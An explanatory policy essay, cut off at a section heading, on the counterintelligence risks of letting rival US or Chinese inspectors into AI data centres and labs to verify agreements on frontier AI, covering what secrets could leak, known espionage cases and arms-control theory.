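# Counterintelligence risks of admitting rival inspectors into AI facilities

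## Why would rival inspectors enter an AI facility, and what would they find there?

Counterintelligence means finding and thwarting foreign spies. It takes an unusual form in arms control because a state that signs an agreement may have to open sensitive sites to officials of the country it most suspects of spying on it. Several proposed agreements on advanced AI would create this problem in data centres and laboratories, where the machines that inspectors want to check also hold some of the owner's most valuable secrets.

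Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every large training run, the long computation on thousands of specialised chips that produces an AI model. Some months later, one country notices that a data centre in the other has doubled its power supply, although no training has been declared there. The owner replies that the chips are answering customers' queries, and the first country asks to inspect the site.

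The case is invented, but its parts come from published proposals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme where developers notify their government or an international body before they train a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power check the notice before granting access. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, go further and propose that the United States and China lead a group of states that caps the size of training runs. Their proposal centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other.

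No state yet admits a rival's inspectors to its AI facilities. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but this is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by American and Chinese researchers, concludes that verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research and testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

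The host is the state, company or facility under inspection. Technical papers call it the prover because it has to prove that it complies. The inspecting side, or verifier, is the rival state or international body that checks compliance. In a reciprocal agreement, each power is both host and verifier. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties for *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* and found that bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. A bilateral deal between the United States and China that followed this pattern would put each country's officials in the other's data halls.

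A state would first check what it could from outside, using its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. Satellite images can reveal the construction of data centres and power lines. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that the images can be used to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one, and think it may be hard to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. In the invented case, a satellite would show the new power supply but not whether the chips are training a model or answering queries.

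### The layout of the site

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives the clearest public description of the inside of an AI facility. It divides the computing environment into four zones.

Most of what a visitor would notice is in the computing zone. Its basic unit is the accelerator, a chip specialised for AI arithmetic. Each server holds several accelerators, and servers are stacked in racks that stand in rows. Very fast links join accelerators within a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks, so the whole hall can work on one job. Memory attached to the accelerators holds the model's parameters while it runs, so an inspector who has come only to count chips stands within arm's reach of the model. The inspector would learn nothing from looking at a closed metal case, but might learn something with a probe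 or a spare cable.

The storage zone holds training data, much of it raw, and saved copies of models. It also exchanges data with systems elsewhere. Users and administrators log in through the access zone, which connects the site to outside networks. AI data centres descend from scientific supercomputers, where administrators use the management zone to schedule jobs, configure machines, control identities, keep audit records and look for vulnerabilities. From this zone's logs, inspectors would learn much of what they want to know about what the chips have been doing, but also a good deal about how the host defends itself.

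The fence, the building, the power and cooling plant, the supply chain and the staff are outside these zones. Guo and Tomlinson leave them to a companion project, but inspectors could not ignore them, because the electricity meter is one of the few instruments that register the chips' activity without access to a computer.

Much of the research happens outside the data halls, in offices that may be in another city and connect to the machines over a network. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the methods behind a model are found on developers' hard drives, in documents and collaboration tools, in messages, and in the heads of researchers and executives. A technician who replaces failed servers may know very little about these methods. An agreement that confined inspectors to data halls would keep them away from most of this information,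 though they might ask to interview the researchers.

### What the host has to protect

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run and adapt the model without repeating the research or training, which is why RAND, the American research organisation, called them an AI company's "crown jewels" in 2024. The weights are kept in storage and, when the model is in use, in the memory of the computing zone.

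Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. They include new model designs, ways of selecting training data, techniques that improve a model after its main training, and tricks that make it run faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who obtained it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. The thief would need its own chips, data and engineers to use the technique, which protects a host against poor adversaries but does little against a rival great power. A stolen copy of a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them, but some methods can be explained in a short conversation, whereas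 weights are a large digital file.

The host's security practices protect everything else in the facility. They include where the cameras point, who holds which credentials, how the networks are divided and which alarms bring a response. These details would not help another company build a model, but an intelligence service could use them to plan a later theft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to these sites, and both would benefit from knowing which defences are weak. The host cannot hide all of this from inspectors, because they have to walk through the defences to get in.

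A site may also hold other secrets, such as customers' data. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty might have to cover those uses. At a site used for such work, the host would be protecting ordinary state secrets as well as its AI.

### What an inspection would have to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks verification into smaller claims: the host's declared uses of its chips are accurate and obey the rules, its known data centres have no large undeclared uses, and it has no hidden data centres. A host that cheats needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the inspecting side has little reason to settle for the claims that are easiest to show.

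| Claim to check | What inspectors might do | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| The declared chips are there and stay there | Count chips, check the identifiers of a random sample, install cameras, watch the gates | Data halls and exits; no code |
| No undeclared large training run | Restrict links between groups of chips, measure power or traffic, re-run some declared jobs | From cabling and meters up to job records, code and data |
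| The declared model is the one running | Match the weights and code in use against those declared | The running system, preferably through a trusted device |
| The model passed the agreed tests | Run the tests on that same model | Use of the model in a setting both sides trust |
| No hidden data centres | Trace chip production and sales, interview staff, hear whistleblowers, use intelligence | Records and people, many of them outside the site |

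Chip counts are the least intrusive demand, and Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin them within a year. They still carry some risk, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even locations and computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Baker and colleagues are less worried about declarations of ownership, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. That precedent is reassuring about locations, but less so about exact capacity, which indicates how large a model the host could train.

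Ruling out secret training is much harder, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. One approach is to account for their time. Take a site with 10,000 chips over a 30-day month:

10,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days = 7.2 million chip-hours

If inspectors can confirm that 6.8 million of those hours went on answering queries, they still have to work out whether a forbidden run would fit into the 400,000 that remain unexplained. Such a run might be spread over several sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run, so inspectors may need to visit fairly small data centres, and more hosts would face the problem.

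How much access inspectors need to confirm the 6.8 million hours depends on the method. In one that Scher and Thiergart favour, the host wires its chips into small groups, of 128 for example, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry text answers but not the heavy exchange of updates that training across groups requires. Inspectors could check the wiring by looking at network equipment and leaving cameras behind, without seeing any code. But the restriction may hinder legitimate work with images and video, and a change in training methods could make it ineffective.

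Inspectors who rely on power readings alone are easier to fool, since a host might disguise training by running it 20% slower. The readings would be more useful if the host briefly showed inspectors the code for an approved job while they recorded its power use. After that, they would need only the meter. The most thorough method is to rerun a sample of declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. This requires the code itself, and Scher and Thiergart write that in some futures such code would be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

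Inspectors who test a model must also confirm that it is the one in service, because the host could submit a harmless model and run a different one. The inspectors have secrets to protect too, since a host that saw the test questions in advance could prepare the model to pass. Some current chips offer a sealed mode of computing meant to let two parties combine private data and see only an agreed result. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state, and they add that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

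### How information could leave

Collateral information is anything an inspection reveals beyond whether the host is complying. An inspector checking whether a site is training a model may also learn how the operator cools its racks or how often its chips fail. Some of this is trivial and some may not be, and the host cannot always tell which in advance. Collateral information can leak through people, equipment or requests for data.

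An inspector may read a screen in passing and remember it, and an engineer trying to be helpful may explain too much. A visit also lets a foreign intelligence officer meet staff who could become sources later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists to rate the ways algorithmic secrets might leak, and they considered human intelligence and weaknesses in personnel and procedures highly feasible for adversaries at every level of capability. These are expert opinions about AI companies in general. Nobody has measured the risk during a treaty inspection, where the foreign official would have a legitimate reason to be in the room.

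Inspection equipment may collect more than its purpose requires. Baker and colleagues consider network taps, devices on data cables that would intercept traffic between chips so that both sides could compare it with the declared work. That traffic can include the host's code, and a tap with a hidden function would be a spying device that the host had agreed to install. Even an instrument with no hidden function can open a side channel, an unintended path for information such as radio emissions, sound, timing or power use. Power use varies with the computation, which makes a power meter useful to inspectors but also means it could reveal information the host wants to protect.

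Inspectors can request data without visiting the facility. Under Baker and colleagues' framework, hosts would declare weights, training and usage data, training code and intermediate results. Baker and colleagues want hosts to submit these only through technology that checks the contents without exposing them, since a plain copy would reveal what the host is trying to protect. Smaller requests can also expose secrets, since explaining why one job used so much memory may require revealing an unpublished method.

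Ordinary cybersecurity treats a hostile agent inside the building as a failure of defence, but in a treaty inspection the host agrees to admit a suspected spy and must show that person enough of the truth to be convincing. Baker and colleagues note that if the host refuses to cooperate, inspectors could presume a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Harack and colleagues call the underlying conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

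The host's counterintelligence officers must therefore decide what visitors may see, whom they may meet and what they may bring in or take out, and then watch for signs of collection beyond the agreed task. Unlike defenders facing an anonymous hacker, the officers know who the visitors are. A state whose inspectors are caught stealing may lose its access, so it has reason to act as what cryptographers call a covert adversary, one that cheats or spies only when it expects to escape detection. A safeguard that would probably expose a theft can be worth having against such an adversary even if it could not physically prevent the theft.

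## What could a rival learn from an inspection that it could not get otherwise?

Foreign intelligence services already spy on AI companies, so an inspection adds only what a rival could not learn without it. How much that is varies from small to large across assets, and depends largely on how much data a spy would have to carry out.

### Moving a model out of the building

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the channel's capacity in bits per second. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte (eight bits) per parameter, and a channel that carries 5 kilobits per second:

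70 billion × 8 bits = 5.6 × 10^11 bits

5.6 × 10^11 bits ÷ 5,000 bits per second = 1.12 × 10^8 seconds, or about three and a half years

The example comes from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the hidden channels through which data might leave a data centre. MIRI was concerned about a host smuggling data past the inspecting side's monitors, but the arithmetic is the same when an inspector does the smuggling. A 30-kilobyte note on a training method, roughly 5,000 words of plain text, contains 240,000 bits and would pass through the same channel in 48 seconds.

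| What leaves | At 5 kilobits per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-kilobyte note | 48 seconds | A quarter of a second | Almost at once |
| 70-billion-parameter model (70 gigabytes) | 3.5 years | 6.5 days | 9 minutes |
| 1-terabyte model | 51 years | 3 months | 2.2 hours |

The leading models are closest to the terabyte row, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). IAPS considers weights unusually defensible because nobody can memorise or recite a file that large. A thief could shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, but halving the precision would only halve the transfer time, and the copy would work less well.

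A stolen model is also worth less the longer the theft takes. Chinese models have trailed the American leaders by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In that time, a channel of 5 kilobits per second would carry 11.5 gigabytes. That is about a sixth of the 70-billion-parameter model, too little to be of much use. By the time the rest arrived, the thief's own engineers would probably have built something better.

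An escorted visitor without a storage device has almost no chance of leaving with the weights. The risk is greater if the visitor brings a drive, since one that holds a terabyte fits in a pocket. But the visitor would still have to connect it to a machine that holds the weights and would release them unencrypted, so a host can remove most of the risk by searching visitors and blocking unused ports.

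Equipment that stays behind has more time to collect data and may have more capacity. Cables inside a data centre carry many gigabits per second, so a recording device on the right cable could copy a whole model in minutes or hours while the host was loading the model onto the chips. The copy would then have to leave the site, either over the device's own outgoing connection or in its memory when an inspector collected the device, and the host would most want to control those two routes.

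None of these limits helps if the agreement requires the host to hand over a copy of the model, for instance so that inspectors can test it in their own laboratory. The host would then depend on its rival's honesty and ability to keep out everyone else's spies.

### Carrying an idea in one's head

Limits on bandwidth and luggage do little to protect algorithmic secrets that an inspector can remember. At the 2025 workshop behind the RAND study of these secrets, participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other methods are much harder to remember. A custom training system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and someone who glimpsed it on a screen would remember an outline at best.

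Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods are worth more than any single model, because a method stays useful from one model to the next while a stolen model becomes outdated. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, so a rival that acquired a year's worth of methods could in principle match a model with about a third of the chips. The side with fewer chips has more to gain from this. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%.

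One inspector is unlikely to pick up anything close to a year's worth of methods, and some methods lose their value within weeks because competitors find them independently. What inspectors could learn depends mainly on where the agreement sends them. Those who count chips and check cabling would mostly meet technicians. An agreement that restricted research would send them to the researchers, because inspecting the chips alone would reveal too little. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight advanced chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

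Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify research restrictions includes full-time auditors inside AI companies, interviews with researchers, advance review of research plans and monitoring software on employees' devices. Any of these would regularly expose unpublished methods to the inspecting side. Another option in the catalogue is an AI system that screens the host's code and passes only findings about compliance to the inspectors. This would protect the details, but even a short finding can be informative. Scher gives the example of a notice that some code implements a novel training algorithm, from which a rival would learn that the host has found something new and roughly where to look.

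An inspector expert enough to judge whether code breaks the rules can usually also see why it is clever. The host could insist on less expert inspectors, but the inspecting side would object that they are easier to fool.

### Learning how the site defends itself

Knowledge of the host's defences makes a later theft easier. Without an inspection, an intelligence service might need months to learn the guard routines, the layout of the internal network and which systems lack security updates, and it would risk alerting the host.

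On a single tour, inspectors could see how many doors take two people to open and how staff react to an alarm. A device on the host's network could map the machines around it during normal operation. Data requests may help a rival most, because an equipment inventory that lists software versions shows an attacker which known flaws to try.

Some of the damage is temporary, because the host can change passwords, install updates and alter patrols after a visit. It cannot easily move walls, cable ducts or the electricity supply. Repeated visits would also show how quickly the host usually repairs weaknesses.

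This kind of information is also useful for sabotage. Thiergart (2025) warned in *Security*, a conference talk on data centres and model weights, that stolen algorithmic secrets can help an adversary plan better-informed sabotage. The same reasoning applies more directly to knowledge of a site's cooling and power.

### Drawing conclusions from ordinary records

Figures that look harmless can reveal a good deal when a rival combines them. A chip count is an example. Suppose that a site has 100,000 chips, that each can perform 10^15 operations per second, and that a training run uses 40% of that capacity for 90 days:

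100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

An inspection could let a rival estimate the largest model that the site could train in a season. Power records might also show when the host started and finished training its next model, because a training run keeps the chips busy around the clock, while customers' use of a model rises and falls during the day.

Records of outages show how often the chips fail. For an American inspector in a Chinese data centre full of domestically made chips, the failure rate might be the most useful figure available, because it would indicate how well Chinese industry is coping with American export controls. The failure rate would have almost nothing to do with whether the site complied with a limit on training.

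A rival can also learn from the ratio between two declared figures. Suppose the host states that its chips spent 6.8 million chip-hours answering queries in a month, and a separate declaration gives the output as 68 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. That is 10 million tokens per chip-hour. If the rival's engineers get only half as much from a similar chip and model, they learn that a better method exists. They do not know what it is, but they have a reason to look for it and a rate to aim for.

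The rival could already learn some of this without an inspection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer parts of a model's design from published test results, the model's answers and how quickly it produces them. A paying customer can collect such evidence from anywhere. Inspection data would add more about internal capacity, failure rates and schedules, which are harder to observe from outside.

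### What rivals obtain without an inspection

Hacking is the most familiar route. In early 2023 an intruder entered an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the design of its technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The intruder apparently did not reach training data or algorithms. OpenAI told its staff and board, but the public learned of the breach only in 2024. IAPS notes that the company did not notify the authorities because it had concluded that the intruder was acting alone. The theft fits the arithmetic above, since the intruder took details from staff discussions.

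State hackers also steal larger collections of technical material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. The group stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built, which parts it used and who supplied them. It used AI to automate much of its work, including rebuilding its hacking tools whenever security software detected them. The victim was not a leading AI laboratory, but the case shows how much a competent intelligence service can learn about a technical product without visiting the factory.

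In the best-documented theft by an insider, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023, prosecutors said, and in 2023 founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. The files described Google's AI chips, the links between them and the software that makes thousands of them work as one machine, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Inspectors in a data hall would have to learn about similar subjects.

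A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, as The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but this one employee had still taken thousands of pages from Google. In September Ding received a sentence of a year in prison less one day, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and in October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to the case, according to Hess (2026)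 in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Rivals can also hire people who know the secrets. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit former employees. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI, so a few well-chosen job offers might bring in more knowledge than several inspections. A new employee can spend years explaining and improving a method that an inspector could only describe from what he or she saw.

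A rival can gain physical access without a treaty by renting space in a shared building. In a colocation data centre, several companies rent racks in the same hall and share its power and cooling. Shah and Feldman (2026) report in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that such sites make up more than 90% of the world's public data centres and hold about a fifth of its computing capacity. American and Chinese companies are competing for space in Southeast Asia, and landlords seldom advertise who their other tenants are. Shah and Feldman argue that a tenant or technician could tamper with a neighbour's equipment more easily than a hacker could break in from abroad, but they give no example of a stolen model. They add that in early 2026 the Trump administration shelved a draft restriction on Chinese equipment in American data centres.

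The largest known transfer of AI capability between the two countries is through distillation, which requires no access to a building. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies do this legitimately with their own models, but a competitor can do it by sending huge numbers of questions to someone else's. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba.

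In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI backed the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They listed six Chinese companies and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Beijing warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Distillation is difficult to block. Just Security notes that operators replaced banned accounts within hours, and Martindale describes buying other people's conversations with a model as another route that is hard to close.

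It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. SCSP, an American policy organisation, reports similar scores for the two countries' best models on an index of more than 50 tests, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. It cautions that such scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the Chinese companies' own engineering. But the distillation campaigns do weaken one argument against inspections, because a rival that can reproduce much of a model's behaviour by asking it questions has less reason to risk a treaty by stealing the weights. Distillation is less useful against models the host has not released, which an agreement on advanced AI might most need to cover.

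Some developers publish their models' weights. DeepSeek did so with R1 in January 2025, and Thiergart observed that year that China might be publishing the weights of most of its models. American inspectors would have little reason to steal weights they could download. They would be more interested in unreleased models, the performance of Chinese chips and any military use of the site. Chinese inspectors in the United States would gain more from stealing weights, because the leading American companies keep theirs secret. A reciprocal agreement with identical rules would therefore expose the two sides to different losses.

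### How well AI companies withstand state attackers

Most of this debate uses a scale introduced in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. The scale sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and pairs each class with a security level (SL) that should stop it.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate scale of one operation |
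|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers on opportunistic attacks | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with good access |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state services | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
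| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 achievable, informally estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. Companies may have improved since. After consulting 21 experts, IAPS concluded that new AI data centres were not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers.

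The 2024 report listed 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a co-author's company. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six that apply specifically to algorithmic secrets, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing out information in conversation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the report's highest security level into requirements for AI data centres. RAND has since studied compliance in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries to see how governments might get AI developers to adopt security standards.

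If a laboratory is at SL2 or SL3, a determined state can probably already steal what it wants, so inspectors probably add little risk. The added risk grows as security improves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues associate SL4 with measures that include a ban on outside devices in secure research areas, and at SL5 they add government-style vetting of everyone who works with the most sensitive secrets. A foreign official who arrives with instruments is an exception to both rules, so an inspection might be the easiest way to steal secrets from a site that otherwise meets SL5.

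A company that admits inspectors now exposes its weak defences, but if it waits until it is secure, it will see inspectors as a bigger departure from its normal practice.

### The added risk, asset by asset

No rival has inspected a leading AI laboratory, so any estimate has to combine the arithmetic, the evidence about existing espionage and some judgement. The ratings below are for inspections in which the host escorts and searches visitors.

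| Asset | People | Equipment | Data requests | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Too large to remember; a hidden drive is the main worry | Serious if a device can read internal traffic and send data out | Severe if the host must hand over a copy | Low for a short visit, high for untrusted equipment or copies |
| Algorithmic secrets | Easy to remember; interviews are the main worry | Code and design details in captured traffic | Code, research plans and explanations of unusual jobs | Low in data halls, high in research offices |
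| Security practices | Visible on any tour | A device can map the network around it | Inventories and logs | Moderate on every visit, and rising with repetition |

MIRI's survey supports the low risk rating for model weights on a short visit. MIRI expects that guarded facilities could limit hidden channels to a few kilobits per second, using defensive equipment that costs less than 1% as much as the computers it surrounds. The estimate rests on three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the complete design against a state. MIRI's argument also relies on a covert adversary's fear of exposure. That fear would do less to restrain an inspector who only memorizes things, since there may be nothing to detect.

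Shah and Feldman are more worried about physical access in general, and their examples of altered parts and hidden devices would apply to inspectors as well as to tenants. The comparison is imperfect because a maintenance contractor may work alone in a shared hall many times a year, while the host would choose an inspector's route and watch every step. However, an inspector would have the right to ask how the site works, which a contractor usually lacks.

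In discussions held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing, shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, while experts from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential for defending against states. Intelligence veterans would presumably advise a government on whether to accept inspectors, so the more cautious view may have more influence in negotiations than it does inside AI companies.

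Rivals already learn so many algorithmic secrets through job offers, careless conversation and employees like Ding that inspections confined to data halls would probably add little. Permanent auditors in research offices could learn more, because they could follow a project from its first idea to its results and see which approaches failed. A rival would otherwise need a well-placed insider for that. Knowing which approaches failed saves a competitor money, even though those approaches never appear in a product.

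Even a modest inspection would probably add most to what a rival knows about security practices. Distillation reveals nothing about a building's alarms, and a newly hired researcher may know very little about its network. A hacker or an insider could supply some of this information, but an inspector could confirm it on site. Thiergart argues that the incentive to sabotage a competitor's AI systems will rise steeply once AI does much of its own research and the two countries are nearly level. A rival that had no need to steal a model might then still want to know how to stop one from running.

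## Why has fear of spying blocked agreements?

Rival states rarely agree to limit their arms, although doing so would save both of them money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom allow the access that would prove their compliance because it would also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war or an arms race. They consider the common explanation, that each state expects the other to cheat in secret, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side look.

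### A bargain with two limits

For an agreement to last, inspectors need enough access to deter the host from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Under their security requirement, that access must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to abandon the agreement and exploit what it has learned. If deterring cheating requires more access than the host can safely allow, the two states cannot make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

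Coe and Vaynman derive this from a game in which two states divide a disputed good over many rounds. One state can invest in arms, which costs money and may fail. The other can make concessions, arm in response or go to war. The first state also decides whether to admit monitors, who sometimes miss cheating but never raise a false alarm. In the game, monitoring costs nothing to run, and admitting monitors never helps the host in a later conflict. Similar results hold when both states can arm and inspect each other, as the United States and China would.

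A much simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how the two limits interact. Suppose a host would gain 60 by cheating undetected and lose 40 if caught. If inspectors catch cheating with probability p, the host has no reason to cheat as long as:

40p ≥ 60(1 − p), so p ≥ 0.6

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 30 to the inspecting side, and that better access yields more valuable secrets. At a site with few other secrets, exploiting them would be worth 40p, so the inspecting side keeps its word as long as:

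40p ≤ 30, so p ≤ 0.75

Any access that gives inspectors a 60% to 75% chance of catching a cheat will support a deal. At a site with more secrets, exploiting them might be worth 60p, which would lower the upper limit to 50%. Inspectors would still need a 60% chance of catching a cheat to deter cheating, so no level of access would work.

Without the security requirement, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. The host could grant complete access, so its rival would see any violation at once and respond just as it would have with no agreement.

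The theory also explains why an honest host might refuse inspectors. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to the office that ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. Saddam feared that the visits would help the United States overthrow the regime, while senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A rule that treats refusal as proof of a violation would have led to the same mistake.

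### The historical cases

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq, the arms talks between the world wars and the Cold War.

| Negotiation | Could a rival see enough from outside? | Risk from inspectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | None needed | Limits without inspections |
| Air and land forces between the wars | No | High | No agreement |
| Freeze on nuclear missiles and bombers, 1964 | No | High | No agreement |
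| SALT I, on missile launchers, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | None needed | Limits without inspections |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | High | No agreement |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Low, after negotiators narrowed the inspections | Ban with inspections |
| Iraq's weapons, 1990–2003 | No | High for the regime | No agreement, then war |

A host may want to keep inspectors out to hide weakness. Between the wars, Britain's stocks of war material fell dangerously low, and the Admiralty warned that inspectors might find out. France would then have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. An AI company with poor security has a similar motive to keep inspectors out.

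The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that the trade-off matters widely. But a few expensive rivalries can account for a share that large, so the figure does not show how often the trade-off decides the outcome of a negotiation.

States can avoid the problem by limiting only what they can see from outside, but such limits can leave other ways to increase capability. American satellites could count launchers more reliably than missiles, so SALT I limited launchers. Shearer (1985), a US Air Force colonel, points out in the monograph *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* that this encouraged both sides to put more warheads on each missile. A CIA official who sent the monograph to the agency's director still wondered why anyone would want limits so detailed that a country as secretive as the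 Soviet Union had to admit inspectors. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on buildings or power supplies. Satellites could help check it, but developers could get around it by training more efficiently.

### Where AI computing belongs

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley (2026) applies to AI in *Proving the Negative*, use two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors will come across.

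A nuclear missile in a silo is easy to recognise, and the silo contains little else of interest. Biotechnology is harder to inspect because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a dead zone for arms control. The treaty that bans biological weapons still has no standing inspection system, partly because of these problems and partly because of quarrels over export controls and other political disputes.

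The table gives Vaynman and Volpe's ratings for four technologies and extends their scales to two possible rules for AI computing.

| Technology or rule | Telling permitted from forbidden | Other secrets nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Easy | Few |
| Nuclear fuel production | Hard | Few |
| Warships | Easy | Many |
| Modern biotechnology | Hard | Many |
| Limit on the number of AI chips at a site | Fairly easy once inspectors are inside | Many |
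| Limit on the size of training runs | Hard | Many |

Daley places AI computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large training cluster is a physical installation that needs power, cooling and thousands of chips, but the same cluster may serve commercial customers, military programmes and intelligence analysis. AI chip production is also unusually concentrated. Many steps involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear industry's controlled dual-use goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Belfield sees this as a reason to borrow from nuclear inspections.

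Concentration in the chip industry helps inspectors trace chips, but it does not reduce the number of secrets at the sites that use them. States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly because a civilian reactor reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces or industry. A data centre that serves banks, ministries and an AI laboratory could reveal much more. The nuclear comparison would fit AI better if developers kept their largest training runs at separate sites used for little else.

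Vaynman and Volpe were pessimistic about limits on military AI, which they expected to fall into the dead zone, but they were mainly considering systems whose purpose is visible only in their code. Rules about hardware have better prospects, and a chip count is more promising than a cap on training.

### Better instruments can make matters worse

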